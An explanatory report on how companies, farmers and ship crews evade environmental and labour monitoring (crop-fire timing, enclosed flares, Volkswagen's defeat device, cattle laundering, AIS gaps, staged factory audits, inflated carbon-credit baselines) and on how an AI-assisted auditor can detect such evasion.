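Farmers in north-west India burn rice stubble so they can plant the next crop quickly. The smoke adds to Delhi's severe autumn pollution, and the authorities try to stop the burning with fines and subsidised machinery. India's official fire counts rely mainly on polar-orbiting satellites, which pass over between about 10:30 am and 1:30 pm and again at night. They detect only fires that are burning when they pass.

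The fires' peak moved from about 1:30 pm in 2020 to about 5 pm by 2024, according to a study by Indian Space Research Organisation researchers that NASA cites. They used a European geostationary satellite, which stays above the same part of the Earth and takes an image every 15 minutes. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist based at NASA, found a similar shift with a South Korean geostationary satellite.

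The Indian research group iFOREST reached the same conclusion for large fires in Punjab. More than 90% of them started after 3 pm in 2024 and 2025, up from 3% in 2021, according to The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025). Since 2019, most large fires in neighbouring Haryana have also burned after 3 pm.

India's environment ministry reported 5,114 fires in Punjab and 662 in Haryana in 2025, down 53% in a year and more than 90% since 2021, according to Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* (2026). Jethva's count from the geostationary satellite was higher in 2025 than in 2024, although still below the counts for 2021 to 2023. The two kinds of satellite therefore showed opposite trends over the latest year.

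Burning fell over the longer period, though by less than the official count showed. A burned field stays dark for days, so a satellite can map it whatever time of day it burned. By this measure, the burnt area in Punjab fell 37%, from 31,447 square kilometres in 2022 to about 20,000 in 2025. In Haryana it fell about 24%, from 11,633 square kilometres in 2019 to 8,812 in 2025, with no steady trend in between.

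It is less certain that farmers changed the hour to escape the satellites. Researchers at the Space Applications Centre, which built the sensor on one of India's geostationary satellites, think they did, and point out that the burning window also narrowed. The timing is consistent with this, and Shaastra reports that farmers knew when the satellites passed. But none of this is direct evidence of motive, such as a survey of farmers or a comparison between areas with and without fines. Some farmers may have been avoiding inspectors who visit during office hours, and the harvest may have changed. An auditor can correct the count without knowing the motive, since the satellites miss the late fires whatever the reason.

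The undercount also has causes other than timing. Shaastra describes a study in which the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a Delhi research organisation, bought very detailed images of 74 square kilometres of Punjab for two days in November 2020. The images showed 169 fires. VIIRS recorded seven, and an older sensor recorded none. Since fires in 2020 still peaked near the time of the satellite pass, most of the missed fires were probably too small or too brief to detect.

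Burning in the evening may have made the pollution worse, because the lowest layer of air is shallower then and the wind weaker, so smoke builds up near the ground overnight. Some modelling supports this, according to NASA. If farmers moved their fires to avoid detection, the monitoring may have increased the harm it was meant to reduce.

Several geostationary satellites already cover the missing hours, so the extra cost is mostly in analysis. But heat images from India's INSAT-3DS have a resolution of only 4 kilometres, compared with about 350 metres for the best polar-orbiting sensors, and the satellite misses small fires. Mapping burnt area fills part of that gap, and iFOREST wants the government to publish those maps alongside the fire counts. But the maps have trouble with half-burned fields, and a farmer who ploughs soon after burning could hide the evidence. Ground sensors provide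 another check. A Japanese-led project set up 30 cheap air monitors across Punjab, Haryana and Delhi, and the researchers could make sense of the 2024 readings only by assuming that burning peaked in the early evening.

These analyses end with the 2025 season. iFOREST released its figures for that year on 8 December, after the burning had ended, so a comparable assessment of autumn 2026 may still be days or weeks away. Until then, a further fall in the official count would be weak evidence of less burning.

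The farmers, many of them poor, do not have compliance departments as companies do, but their case matters for corporate audits because shifting the time of their fires required no money or technical skill. Satellites that detect methane also follow predictable orbits, and an operator that needs to empty a pipeline for maintenance can often choose the hour. The crop fires show that such a shift is feasible, but they are not evidence that any oil company has made one.

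### Flares without a visible flame

An enclosed combustor burns waste gas inside a tall metal cylinder that hides the flame, so the sensors that track flares from space may not detect it. *Methane Emissions From Gas Flaring Being Hidden From Satellite Monitors* (Brown and Last, 2024) used satellite images to identify what appear to be such devices in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway. Tim Doty, a former Texas regulator, told Brown and Last that enclosed flaring is still flaring. The campaign group Earthworks makes the same complaint about Colorado, where companies still burn gas in enclosed devices despite a ban on routine flaring.

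The industry promotes the equipment as clean, safe and efficient, Common Dreams reports, with some justification. Air-quality rules in some places require companies to destroy waste gas, and an enclosed combustor is an accepted way to comply. The walls shield the flame from wind, so the gas may burn more completely, and neighbours get less light and noise. A company could have bought one for any of these reasons without considering satellites. Brown and Last's evidence covers where the devices are and what they hide, but not why companies chose them.

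A real improvement could still mislead an auditor that relies on a flare's heat signal. Suppose a company sends 1,000 tonnes of methane a year to an open flare that destroys 98% of it. The flare emits about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 20 tonnes of methane, which together equal about 3,260 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the 100-year measure. An enclosed combustor that destroys 99% would halve the methane and bring the total down to about 3,000 tonnes. The heat signal could disappear completely even though emissions would fall by only 8%.

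The company's claim is sound if it says only that it installed cleaner equipment, but false if it cites satellite data to say that it has stopped flaring. The same problem could affect national totals, because a switch to enclosed devices would exaggerate a fall in flaring or hide part of a rise. Nobody seems to have published the count of these devices needed to work out how large the error is.

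Methane sensors on satellites and aircraft are a partial remedy. They can detect a combustor that has failed badly, because methane leaving the cylinder still absorbs sunlight. They can't measure how much gas the device burned, and the combustor in the example leaks only a little over 1 kilogram of methane an hour, well below what any satellite can detect. An infrared camera on the ground can show the hot exhaust and any large leak of unburned gas, but someone has to drive to the site, and the footage doesn't give a yearly total.

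To measure the volume of gas burned, the auditor would need a flow meter on the pipe that feeds the device, which again means relying on equipment the company controls. The auditor can make tampering harder by comparing the meter's readings with the well's oil production. A well that keeps producing oil will usually keep producing gas, so a fall in metered gas without a fall in oil would need explaining.

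### A car that recognised the test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect when regulators were testing them. US regulators tested cars in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. The software checked signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, it ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

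Surprise inspections would have been useless if they had used the same laboratory test. For a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, researchers at West Virginia University instead put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments or the roads for the Volkswagens' results.

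The road measurements showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year while Californian and federal regulators kept testing. In September 2015, it admitted that it had installed the software. The scandal has since cost the company more than €30 billion. The prospect of such a loss should have deterred it at almost any estimated chance of detection, but even an enormous penalty won't deter a company that thinks it can't be caught.

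Zou compares the air-quality results with this case because in both, pollution dropped below its normal level during monitoring. A county that cleans up one day in six relies on knowing the monitoring schedule, so an auditor could prevent this by keeping the schedule secret. But software that detects a test from its conditions would get around a secret schedule too, so the auditor has to measure emissions under the conditions of ordinary use.

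The EU has required road tests for new types of car since 2017. Each test needs portable instruments and a trained driver, so regulators can test only a small sample of cars. The rules must also define a valid trip, including the permitted temperatures and driving styles. A manufacturer could design a car to run cleanly within those limits and less cleanly outside them. Roadside sensors can measure thousands of passing cars, but each reading lasts less than a second and may catch a clean car while it is accelerating hard. Regulators can use the sensors to find models with unusually high average emissions, then buy or borrow a few of those cars from their owners for longer tests.

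## Tracing goods through supply chains

Satellite images can show that someone cleared a patch of forest in 2022, but not whose cattle later grazed there or which products contain the beef. To check a claim such as "deforestation-free" or "no forced labour", an AI auditor also needs records that link a product to the places that produced its ingredients. Most of these records come from companies that want to sell the goods.

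### One shipment of beef

Suppose the food manufacturer sells a "deforestation-free" pie made with Brazilian beef. The calf is born on ranch A, which sells it at about eight months to ranch B. Ranch B raises it and sells it to ranch C for fattening. Ranch C sells it to a slaughterhouse, which ships the boxed meat to an importer in Europe, and the manufacturer buys from the importer.

Each step leaves a record. To move cattle, Brazilian ranchers need a transit permit, which state agencies issue to control disease. The permit lists the two ranches and the number, sex and age of the animals. A separate land registry holds ranch boundaries, which landowners draw themselves. The auditor starts with the slaughterhouse's purchases, follows the permits back from C to B to A, looks up the boundaries and lays them over maps of forest loss. It can then compare the shipping documents with the ship's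 track to see whether the ship called at the stated port on the stated date. AI is useful mainly for classifying satellite images and for matching names and numbers that are written differently across databases.

Records can stop matching the goods even when everyone is honest. Permits cover groups of cattle, so if ranch B mixes 200 calves from ranch A with 300 from elsewhere and then sells 100, the permits can't show where those 100 came from. The slaughterhouse adds to the mixing when it packs cuts from hundreds of animals in a day. If the auditor later finds that ranch A cleared forest, it must either treat everything the plant packed that day as suspect or rely on the plant to have kept the meat separate.

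### What EU law requires

The EU deforestation regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), makes this kind of tracing a legal duty for cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, and for many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, only if the goods are deforestation-free, the producers obeyed local law, including labour law, and a declaration covers the goods.

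"Deforestation-free" means that nobody converted the land where a product was grown or raised from forest to farming after 31 December 2020. A forest is an area of more than half a hectare with trees over 5 metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. Farm plantations don't count as forest, even if they look like it from above.

The operator, the company that first puts the goods on the EU market, must collect the coordinates of every plot, assess the risk and submit a due diligence statement. It can't sell the goods if more than a negligible risk remains. Plots over 4 hectares need a full outline, while smaller ones need only a single point. For cattle, a single point is enough for a ranch of any size, but the operator must list every place where the animals were kept. The beef importer therefore has to report ranches A, B and C, and an auditor still needs the land registry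 to learn how far each one extends. The coordinates must have six decimal places, which is precise to about 11 centimetres, but this doesn't stop anyone from making them up.

These duties apply from 30 December 2026. Individuals and small companies established by the end of 2024 have until 30 June 2027, except for products that the EU's older timber law covered. Abnett (2026), in *EU adds some palm oil products to deforestation law, removes leather*, attributes two years of delay to opposition from Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. The December date still stood at the end of October, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

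The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) delayed the rules again and reduced companies' duties. Only the operator now submits a statement. The pie manufacturer has to keep the importer's details and the statement's reference number, but a supermarket that buys the pies doesn't have to keep the number. An auditor who starts with a pie in the supermarket must therefore work back through trading records to find the ranches. Large downstream companies must still register, and they must investigate if someone brings them well-founded evidence of a violation before they sell the goods. Small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own goods can make a single simplified declaration, with a postal address in place of coordinates.

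In July 2026 the Commission also removed hides and leather from the list of products and added instant coffee, some palm oil derivatives and frozen cattle tongues, which will be covered from 30 December 2027 (European Commission, *EUDR*, 2026). The leather exemption has since become official, according to Eco-Business' *After EU deforestation exemption, leather industry seeks to rebuild trust*. A company importing beef must trace it to every ranch where the animal was kept, but another company can import the same animal's hide without tracing it.

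National authorities must check at least 1% of operators a year for goods from low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. The Commission has classed Brazil as standard risk. A check counts towards the quota once officials have examined the company's procedures and its documents for a particular product. The law allows but doesn't require them to use satellite images, DNA or chemical tests and field visits as well, so an authority could meet its whole quota through paperwork alone.

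Suppose faking the evidence saves an importer €1 million. If the chance of a check is 3% and every check exposes the fake, deterring the importer takes a potential loss of at least €33 million. National law must allow fines of at least 4% of a company's EU turnover, but a 4% fine reaches €33 million only if that turnover exceeds about €830 million. The authorities can also confiscate goods and revenue, and they must choose whom to check according to risk, so an importer that looks suspicious has a higher than 3% chance of being checked. Whether these penalties and checks are enough will depend on how often document checks expose a good forgery, which nobody can measure before enforcement starts.

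### Coordinates and maps

To test a plot, the auditor compares a map of forest at the end of 2020 with later images, and either can be wrong. Cocoa often grows under taller trees, so a map may label an old cocoa farm as forest, and when the farmer cuts down ageing trees to replant, the software reports deforestation. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026) describes persistent problems with data accuracy and lists a December 2025 article about researchers who found gaps in the global maps that companies use to comply. An auditor should therefore check older images before rejecting a flagged plot, since a mistake could shut a small farmer out of the European market.

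Single points also allow gaming. A farmer with 3.9 hectares who cleared one hectare in 2022 can place the point in the older part of the farm. The auditor can check a circle of the stated area around the point, here about 111 metres in radius. But farms aren't round, so the circle will include some of the neighbours' land and miss some of the farmer's.

The simplest fraud is to submit the coordinates of a clean farm that didn't grow the crop, which will pass every map check. The auditor can compare quantities instead. If farms in an area yield about 500 kilograms of cocoa per hectare and a cooperative lists 1,000 hectares, it should have about 500 tonnes to sell. If it sells 900, some of the cocoa probably came from somewhere else. This test works only if the auditor can see all of the cooperative's sales. Otherwise, the cooperative could sell 500 tonnes to each of two exporters and attribute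 both lots to the same farms.

Laboratories can test the goods themselves. The mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) in a plant depends partly on local water and soil, so a laboratory can compare a sample with others from known places. US customs officers have used this method to look for cotton from Xinjiang, which American law presumes to involve forced labour. Reuters reported in 2023 that 13 of 86 tests on clothing and shoes were consistent with Xinjiang cotton. A supplier can't change these results by editing a document, but the method usually identifies a region rather than a farm. In the 2024 study *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, Mortier and colleagues could locate a tree's origin to within about 180 to 230 kilometres. That could expose a false country of origin, but it can't distinguish between two neighbouring plots.

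### Satellite alerts and enforcement

The best evidence that monitoring changes what landowners do comes from Brazil. Under an action plan launched in 2004, the government introduced DETER, a satellite system that alerts the environmental police to newly cleared forest in the Amazon. Fast alerts matter because officers can impose tougher penalties when they catch people in the act.

The effect of fines on deforestation is hard to measure because police go where forest is being cleared. Places with many fines also have a lot of deforestation, which could make fines appear to increase it. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) used cloud cover to get around this problem. The DETER satellite system couldn't detect clearing under cloud, so it sent no alerts for those areas and officers were less likely to go there. The study compared each municipality with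 itself in cloudier and clearer years from 2006 to 2016. In cloudier years, officers issued fewer fines and landowners cleared more forest.

Dividing the change in clearing by the change in fines gives the effect of enforcement. For instance, if extra cloud reduced fines by 10% and increased clearing by 5%, each 1% of enforcement would prevent about 0.5% of clearing. The study estimates that 50% more enforcement cuts clearing by about 25%. This estimate assumes that clouds affect clearing only through the alerts. Rain could also keep people from burning forest, so the study adjusts for weather.

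An earlier version of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), looked for evidence that landowners had moved to the next municipality and found none.

People clearing forest could also have stayed where they were and cleared smaller patches. Brazil's official annual survey, the usual measure of Amazon deforestation, leaves out clearings below 6.25 hectares and land that had already lost its original forest. In *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (2017), Richards and colleagues compared the survey with an independent map of forest loss and with satellite records of fires. The sources diverged after about 2008, once the government had begun to use the survey for policing. The researchers estimated that the survey left out about 9,000 square kilometres cleared between 2008 and 2012.

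Kalamandeen and colleagues found a similar shift across the whole Amazon in *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia*, published in 2018. From 2001–2007 to 2008–2014, the number of new clearings larger than 50 hectares fell by 46%, while the number smaller than 1 hectare rose by 34%.

Neither study shows why people cleared smaller patches. The independent map that Richards and colleagues used also counts the loss of regrown forest, so part of the gap reflects a difference in definitions. Kalamandeen and colleagues included countries that DETER doesn't cover, where small farmers may have been clearing land to grow their own food. A satellite with sharper images also came into use in 2013, which made small clearings easier to find in the last years of their data. A more direct test would compare the number of clearings just below and just above the 6.25-hectare limit. If landowners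 were aiming to stay under it, there should be unusually many clearings of 5 or 6 hectares and unusually few of 7 or 8.

Both sides of this evidence can be right, because enforcement could have prevented much clearing while pushing some of the rest below the detection limit. In that case, any study that relies on the official survey overstates the benefit, but the total area lost can still have fallen, since it takes more than fifty 1-hectare clearings to replace one of over 50 hectares. The EU's definition of forest starts at half a hectare, so a ranch with a 5-hectare clearing can pass Brazil's survey and still fail the EU test. An auditor therefore needs sharper images than the survey uses.

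### Cattle with clean papers

Starting in 2009, large Brazilian meatpackers agreed to stop buying from ranches that had recently cleared forest. *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?* (Gibbs et al., 2016) found that direct suppliers responded quickly. Among ranches selling directly to the meatpacker JBS, the share with recent deforestation fell from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013.

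But the companies were checking only ranch C. If ranch A clears forest and sells its calves to a clean ranch, the slaughterhouse sees only the clean ranch. This is called cattle laundering when the owner does it to hide the cattle's origin, but ordinary trade produces the same pattern because many ranches specialise in one stage of an animal's life. In 2020 Amnesty International traced cattle from farms inside protected reserves in the state of Rondônia to JBS through farms outside them. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs concluded in a 2017 study that displacement to other properties had undermined the agreements' benefits for the forest.

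In a more brazen version, a truck takes cattle straight from ranch A to the slaughterhouse, while the permits show them spending time at ranch C. An AI auditor can check the permits for cattle that leave ranch C the day they arrive, too soon to have been fattened there, and for more cattle than the land could feed. If pasture in the area supports about one animal per hectare and cattle stay a year, a 1,000-hectare ranch can fatten about 1,000 a year, so sales of 4,000 need explaining. Bought feed may account for the excess. A careful launderer will stay within the limit, but the limit still restricts how many animals each clean ranch can cover for.

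These tests need the transit permits, which state agencies often keep confidential. The EU regulation should help, because the importer must now list every ranch where the cattle lived and so has a reason to demand the records. Ear tags that identify each animal would help more, as long as nobody moves the tags between animals.

### Ships that switch off tracking

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Satellites and coastal stations pick up the signals, and auditors can use them to see where a cargo or a catch came from, but the crew controls the transmitter and can interfere with the data.

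Welch and colleagues, in the 2022 study *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for long gaps in the tracks of fishing vessels far from shore, in areas with good reception. They estimated that crews had hidden up to 6% of fishing vessels' activity by switching off AIS. The gaps clustered near the edges of national waters and near places where vessels transfer their catch to other ships, where illegal fish can mix with legal fish. Some crews had other reasons for switching off AIS, such as hiding from pirates or competitors, so an auditor should ask about a gap but not treat it as proof of illegal fishing.

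Many vessels never appear in public tracking. In the 2024 study *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo and colleagues used AI to find vessels in satellite radar images, which work at night and through cloud, and matched them with AIS signals. About three quarters of industrial fishing vessels had no match. Not all of these were hiding, because many countries don't require every fishing vessel to broadcast. Radar gives auditors a check that crews can't switch off, but it doesn't identify vessels and detects them only when a satellite passes.

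Vessel tracks have also served as evidence about labour. In the 2021 study *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor in the world's fishing fleet*, McDonald and colleagues trained a model on a small number of vessels with known cases of forced labour. The model classed between 14% and 26% of about 16,000 vessels as high risk, based on features such as long fishing hours and long periods away from port. Because it learned from so few known cases, it can help inspectors choose which ships to check when they dock, but it can't establish that anyone on board is being forced to work.

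### Factories prepared for the visit

Companies usually support a "no forced labour" claim with site audits, in which an inspector spends a day or two at a factory, reads the payroll and time records, and interviews some workers. Managers who expect the visit can prepare for it. Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates working conditions, reported in *Hidden Harm* (2021) that clothing suppliers in Asia had coached workers on what to tell auditors, falsified records and hidden some workers. Kuruvilla examined a large set of factory audits in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) and judged that nearly half relied on falsified or unreliable information.

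An AI auditor that reads the inspectors' reports will repeat their mistakes, because the reports already contain the coached answers and false time sheets. It can do better with records that the factory keeps for other purposes. Suppose a factory reports that 500 workers each worked 48 hours a week for four weeks, or 96,000 hours in total. If a shirt takes half an hour to make, they could have made 192,000 shirts. Customs data show that the factory shipped 260,000, which would take 130,000 hours, or 65 hours a week per worker. Either people worked much longer than the time sheets say, or another workshop that no auditor visited made some of the shirts.

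That comparison can reveal excessive hours and secret subcontracting, but it gives little evidence of whether workers are free to leave. To judge that, the auditor needs to know about recruitment debts and confiscated passports, which workers are the most likely to report. Interviews are harder for a company to stage when they take place away from the factory, without managers present.

### AI-made photos and papers

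Suppliers also send evidence that no inspector has collected, such as photographs of a farm, training certificates and invoices. The best-documented cases of AI forgery come from other fields. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, told the *Financial Times* that AI-made receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that the delivery company DoorDash had banned a driver who seemed to have used an AI-made photo as proof of a delivery. There seems to be no public case of a supplier passing an environmental or labour audit with AI-made evidence. Such fraud may be rare, or auditors may not have noticed it.

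A supplier has at least as much to gain from faking photographs as a driver does, and photographs used to be harder to fake than text. An auditor can ask for a live video call and choose during the call which room or field to see. It can also accept only photos from cameras that add a digital signature, which shows that a particular device took the picture and that nobody has altered it since. Someone could still use such a camera to photograph a staged scene or a screen. Asking the issuer is still the better way to check certificates and invoices.

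### When suppliers send no data

Often there is no supplier data to forge, because the supplier never sent any. This is usual for Scope 3 emissions, where only 4% of the companies in EcoVadis's figures use primary data from suppliers. Traceability data has similar gaps. A 2023 study of cocoa from Côte d'Ivoire by Renier and colleagues found that more than half of the country's 2019 exports could not be traced through company disclosures even to a cooperative, let alone a farm.

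Companies fill the gap with industry averages, often multiplied by what they spent. Suppose the manufacturer buys €10 million of beef and uses a factor of 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro, which gives 50,000 tonnes. If it negotiates a 10% discount on the same beef, its reported emissions fall by 5,000 tonnes, although the cattle emit as much as before. If it pays more for beef from a ranch with lower emissions, its reported emissions rise. An EcoVadis executive told Tincello that such data can lead companies to underestimate supply-chain emissions by up to three times, though EcoVadis sells supplier ratings and so gains from demand for better data.

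An AI auditor should label each figure as measured, estimated or missing. A claimed cut in Scope 3 emissions means little if most of the total is estimated from spending data.

### Proving a calculation without showing the data

Some suppliers have good data but won't share it, since a list of customers or a factory's energy use could help competitors. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025), in *Emission Impossible*, apply the idea to data centres. The emissions of one customer are:

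customer's emissions = carbon intensity of the electricity × total energy used × customer's share

Suppose the electricity causes 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the data centre used a million kilowatt-hours and the customer's share was 3%. The customer's emissions are then 6,000 kilograms. The operator wants to hide the total and the share because they would reveal how much business it does. It publishes the formula as a set of equations. Software uses the secret numbers to produce a short proof that the operator knows values that satisfy the equations and give 6,000. The customer can check the proof quickly but can't work out the secret numbers from it. Producing a valid proof of a false calculation is practically impossible.

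But the operator could have made the numbers up. An invented total of 500,000 kilowatt-hours would give 3,000 kilograms and an equally valid proof. Man and colleagues want each input to carry a digital signature from a source other than the operator. An electricity meter would sign its own readings, the manufacturer would vouch for the meter, and a trusted authority would vouch for the manufacturer. The proof would also cover these signatures. This still assumes that nobody has bypassed the meter, but the electricity company has a reason to check because it bills from the same readings.

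The customer's share has no such outside source, so the operator could give a low share to customers who check and a high one to those who don't. Man and colleagues suggest also proving that all the shares add up to 100%, but leave this for future work. They acknowledge that no proof can validate data that a company leaves out, and suggest tying carbon accounts to financial accounts to make omissions harder.

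Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading*, use a related tool called a commitment, which works like a locked safe. A firm puts its emissions figure in the safe and hands it over. Nobody can see the figure, and the firm can no longer change it. In mathematical form:

c = E × G + r × H

Here E is the firm's emissions, r is a random number that disguises E, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy but undoing the multiplication would take decades. The firm publishes c. If an auditor selects the firm, the firm reveals E and r, and the auditor recalculates c and checks that it matches. The auditor has to choose H, because anyone who knew how H relates to G could reveal a different emissions figure that still matches c.

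Commitments can be added without revealing the figures they contain. If three firms commit to 40, 25 and 35 tonnes, the sum of their commitments is a commitment to 100. A country can therefore publish its total, and an auditor can confirm it without learning any firm's figure. A firm could help its country understate its total by committing to a negative number, so Li and colleagues suggest adding a proof that each figure lies within a plausible range.

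The same tool can be used to choose which firms to inspect. Suppose a list has 100 firms. The auditor and the country each lock a number in a safe, exchange safes and then open them. If the numbers are 37 and 85, their sum is 122, and subtracting 100 gives firm 22. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to choose before seeing the other's number. Buyers could choose which ranches or factories to visit in the same way, so a supplier couldn't arrange for inspectors to see only its best sites. The method Li and colleagues propose still requires those visits, because only someone at the site can check whether the meter works.

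For the beef, a proof could show that every ranch on the importer's secret list lies outside the mapped clearings. The importer could keep its suppliers private, and the manufacturer could check the claim in seconds. But the proof would still be valid if the importer had left ranch A off the list.

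## Checking carbon credits

The food manufacturer could also buy carbon credits to offset emissions it hasn't cut. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project removed from the air or kept out of it. A good enough instrument could have measured the gas that left a factory's chimney, but credits are calculated from the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. The auditor has to rely on an estimate of the latter, called the baseline, because nobody can observe it, even afterwards.

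Suppose a developer protects 20,000 hectares of tropical forest for five years. The baseline predicts that 1,000 hectares would have disappeared. Satellites show that 400 did, so the developer claims credit for saving 600. But similar forests with no project lost 500 hectares over the same five years, so the real saving is about 100. If clearing a hectare releases 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer sells 180,000 credits for a saving of 30,000 tonnes. A better image classifier wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the baseline, not the satellite figure.

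### How a developer can raise the baseline

Most of the evidence on forest credits concerns REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation). *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) examines four methods approved by Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme in the voluntary market. The developer chooses a reference area, measures how fast it lost forest in the past, and uses that rate to predict losses in the project (the baseline). The table gives an example in which three of the developer's choices could double the baseline even though every image is classified correctly.

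| Choice | Baseline of 500 hectares | Baseline of 1,000 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Reference area | Remote forest that lost 0.5% a year | Forest near a road that lost 1% a year |
| Period | The last five years, when losses averaged 0.5% | The last ten years, which include an earlier boom and average 1% |
| Model | The average of five years in which annual losses rose from 0.3% to 0.7% | The same trend continued for five more years, from 0.8% to 1.2% |

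A developer can earn more credits without changing the baseline by choosing the site carefully. If a region loses 1% of its forest a year, the developer can put the project in an area that would have lost only 0.5% anyway and still use the regional rate.

Two of the four methods add a risk map, which should prevent this. A model ranks every patch of the region by how likely it is to be cleared and assigns the predicted losses to the riskiest patches first. Only losses that fall inside the project count towards its baseline. But developers can build the map with anything from a simple regression to a neural network, and equally valid maps can put the losses in different places. Under the rules, developers must make several maps and use the most accurate, but they still choose which maps to make.

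West, Bomfim and Haya recalculated the baselines of four real projects using all four methods. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. For the forest that lost 400 hectares, a 14-fold difference would mean that the project earned nothing with a baseline of 200 hectares but received credit for 2,400 hectares with a baseline of 2,800.

An inflated baseline doesn't prove that the developer was gaming the rules. An honest developer might have assumed that an alarming trend would continue when it later stopped, and the rules usually fixed the baseline for ten years.

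### What happened in comparable forests

Researchers can test a baseline afterwards by looking at forests that had no project. *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) did this for 12 projects with a method called synthetic control. For each project, the study found a weighted mix of other properties whose past clearing matched the project's, then checked how much forest that mix lost once the project began. If a property weighted 60% lost 600 hectares and one weighted 40% lost 350, the comparison figure would be 500 hectares.

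The researchers also ran the calculation on properties without projects, to learn how large a gap could arise by chance. Four of the 12 projects consistently lost less forest than their comparisons, but only one of those gaps was larger than chance would explain. Brazil's crackdown on deforestation after 2004 had reduced clearing across the region, so baselines drawn from earlier years credited projects with reductions that the government had caused.

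This explanation doesn't cover the next study, because its countries had no comparable national decline. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, applied the method to 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, and found some evidence of reduced clearing at six. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had predicted up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparisons supported only 5.5 million, or about 6%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

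Projects outside forestry have problems too. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. For each type of project, they compared the reductions the studies found with the credits issued, dividing the first by the second.

| Type of project | Share of credits that reflected real reductions |
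|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Changing how US forests are managed | No significant reduction found |

These methods had produced 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. The results imply that only about 16% of those 972 million were real. Probst and colleagues counted the last two types as zero, but a study can miss a small effect, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Zero is plausible for wind power, because credits brought in little compared with electricity sales and companies would probably have built most of the wind farms anyway.

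The forest estimates also depend on who makes them. Two research groups studied the same 26 projects, and one found that 10.5% of the credits were real while the other found 18.5%. Their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. Both groups found heavy over-crediting overall, but an auditor shouldn't condemn a particular project based on one such estimate.

### The dispute over comparison forests

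Certifiers and developers objected to this research. Verra complained that journalists had compared one study's findings with developers' forecasts, although it issues credits for the reductions that projects actually deliver. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made the same complaint about the six-country study, whose projects had issued only 65 million credits. Correcting this and another calculation raised the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, still very low. "Delivered" reductions also depend on the developer's baseline. In the example, the developer receives credit for 600 hectares only after satellites have shown the loss of 400, but the 600 is still calculated by subtracting that loss from the original prediction of 1,000.

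Mitchard and colleagues' criticism of the comparison forests is more serious. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protected dense rainforest in a logging concession. Three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna, and none was in a concession. The study also left out distance to roads, a major influence on clearing. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filtering step from the method, the results for seven project areas reversed. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its comparison to 2,500 hectares more.

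They also argued that the global forest map used in the study hides real savings:

measured saving = true saving × (share of real clearing detected − share of standing forest wrongly marked as cleared)

In dry African forests, where they put these shares at 19% and 8%, a true saving of 100 hectares would appear on the map as 11 hectares. In wet tropical forests, where the shares are 83% and 0.2%, the same saving would appear as about 83 hectares. The map could therefore hide most of the benefit of some African projects, but it can't explain a large gap in rainforest.

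Several of these critics worked for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on a Verra advisory group. These ties are a reason to check their calculations, but the mismatch in the Congo is easy to see in satellite images.

The fullest reply, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, April 2026), combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Some compared whole projects, and others matched tiny plots of forest. The paper compared the results with the certified figures that projects used to claim credits, which answers the complaint about forecasts. West was a co-author and two of the six evaluations were his, so the reply isn't fully independent of the work it defends.

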